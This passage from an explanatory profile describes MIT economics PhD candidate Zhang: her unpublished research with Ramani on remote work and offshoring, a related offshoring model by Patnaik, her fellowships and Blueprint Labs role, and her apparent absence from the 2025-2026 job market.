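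Zhang and Ramani also want to know whether companies become much more efficient, and what happens to workers in the United States and abroad. Whether remote work increases offshoring is hard to determine by comparing companies, because those with many remote workers may also offshore more for other reasons: they are larger, use more software or face more pressure to cut costs. To isolate the effect of remote work, the researchers would need something that changed remote work at some companies without affecting offshoring in other ways.

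A theoretical model by another economist, Patnaik, suggests why the effects may differ between companies. *Services Across Borders* compares hiring an outside supplier abroad with opening an office there. An office has the lowest running costs but is the most expensive to set up. In the model, only the most productive companies open one, while moderately productive companies outsource part of their work. As more companies offshore work, wages abroad rise, which makes offshoring less attractive and limits its growth. Testing these predictions would require data on actual companies.

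Zhang and Ramani do not appear to have published a draft either. The MIT profile describes their questions but gives no findings.

### Position at MIT

An undated Equitable Growth page that was online on August 2, 2026 still described Zhang as a PhD candidate. The page mentions the 2025 Economic Report of the President, so it cannot be older than that report. It lists the Jerry A. Hausman Graduate Dissertation Fellowship as well as her National Science Foundation fellowship.

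She is also a research associate at Blueprint Labs, an MIT research group formerly called the School Effectiveness and Inequality Initiative. Her adviser, Autor (2026), lists himself on his CV as a co-director from 2011. Blueprint Labs' page also lists policies that affect vulnerable workers among her research interests.

MIT Economics' *Job Market Candidates 2025-2026*, a list of doctoral students looking for jobs, has 20 names, and Zhang's is not among them. This suggests she was not seeking an academic job through the department that year, though students can also apply outside this process. As of December 2026, she does not appear to have announced a position to follow her doctorate.
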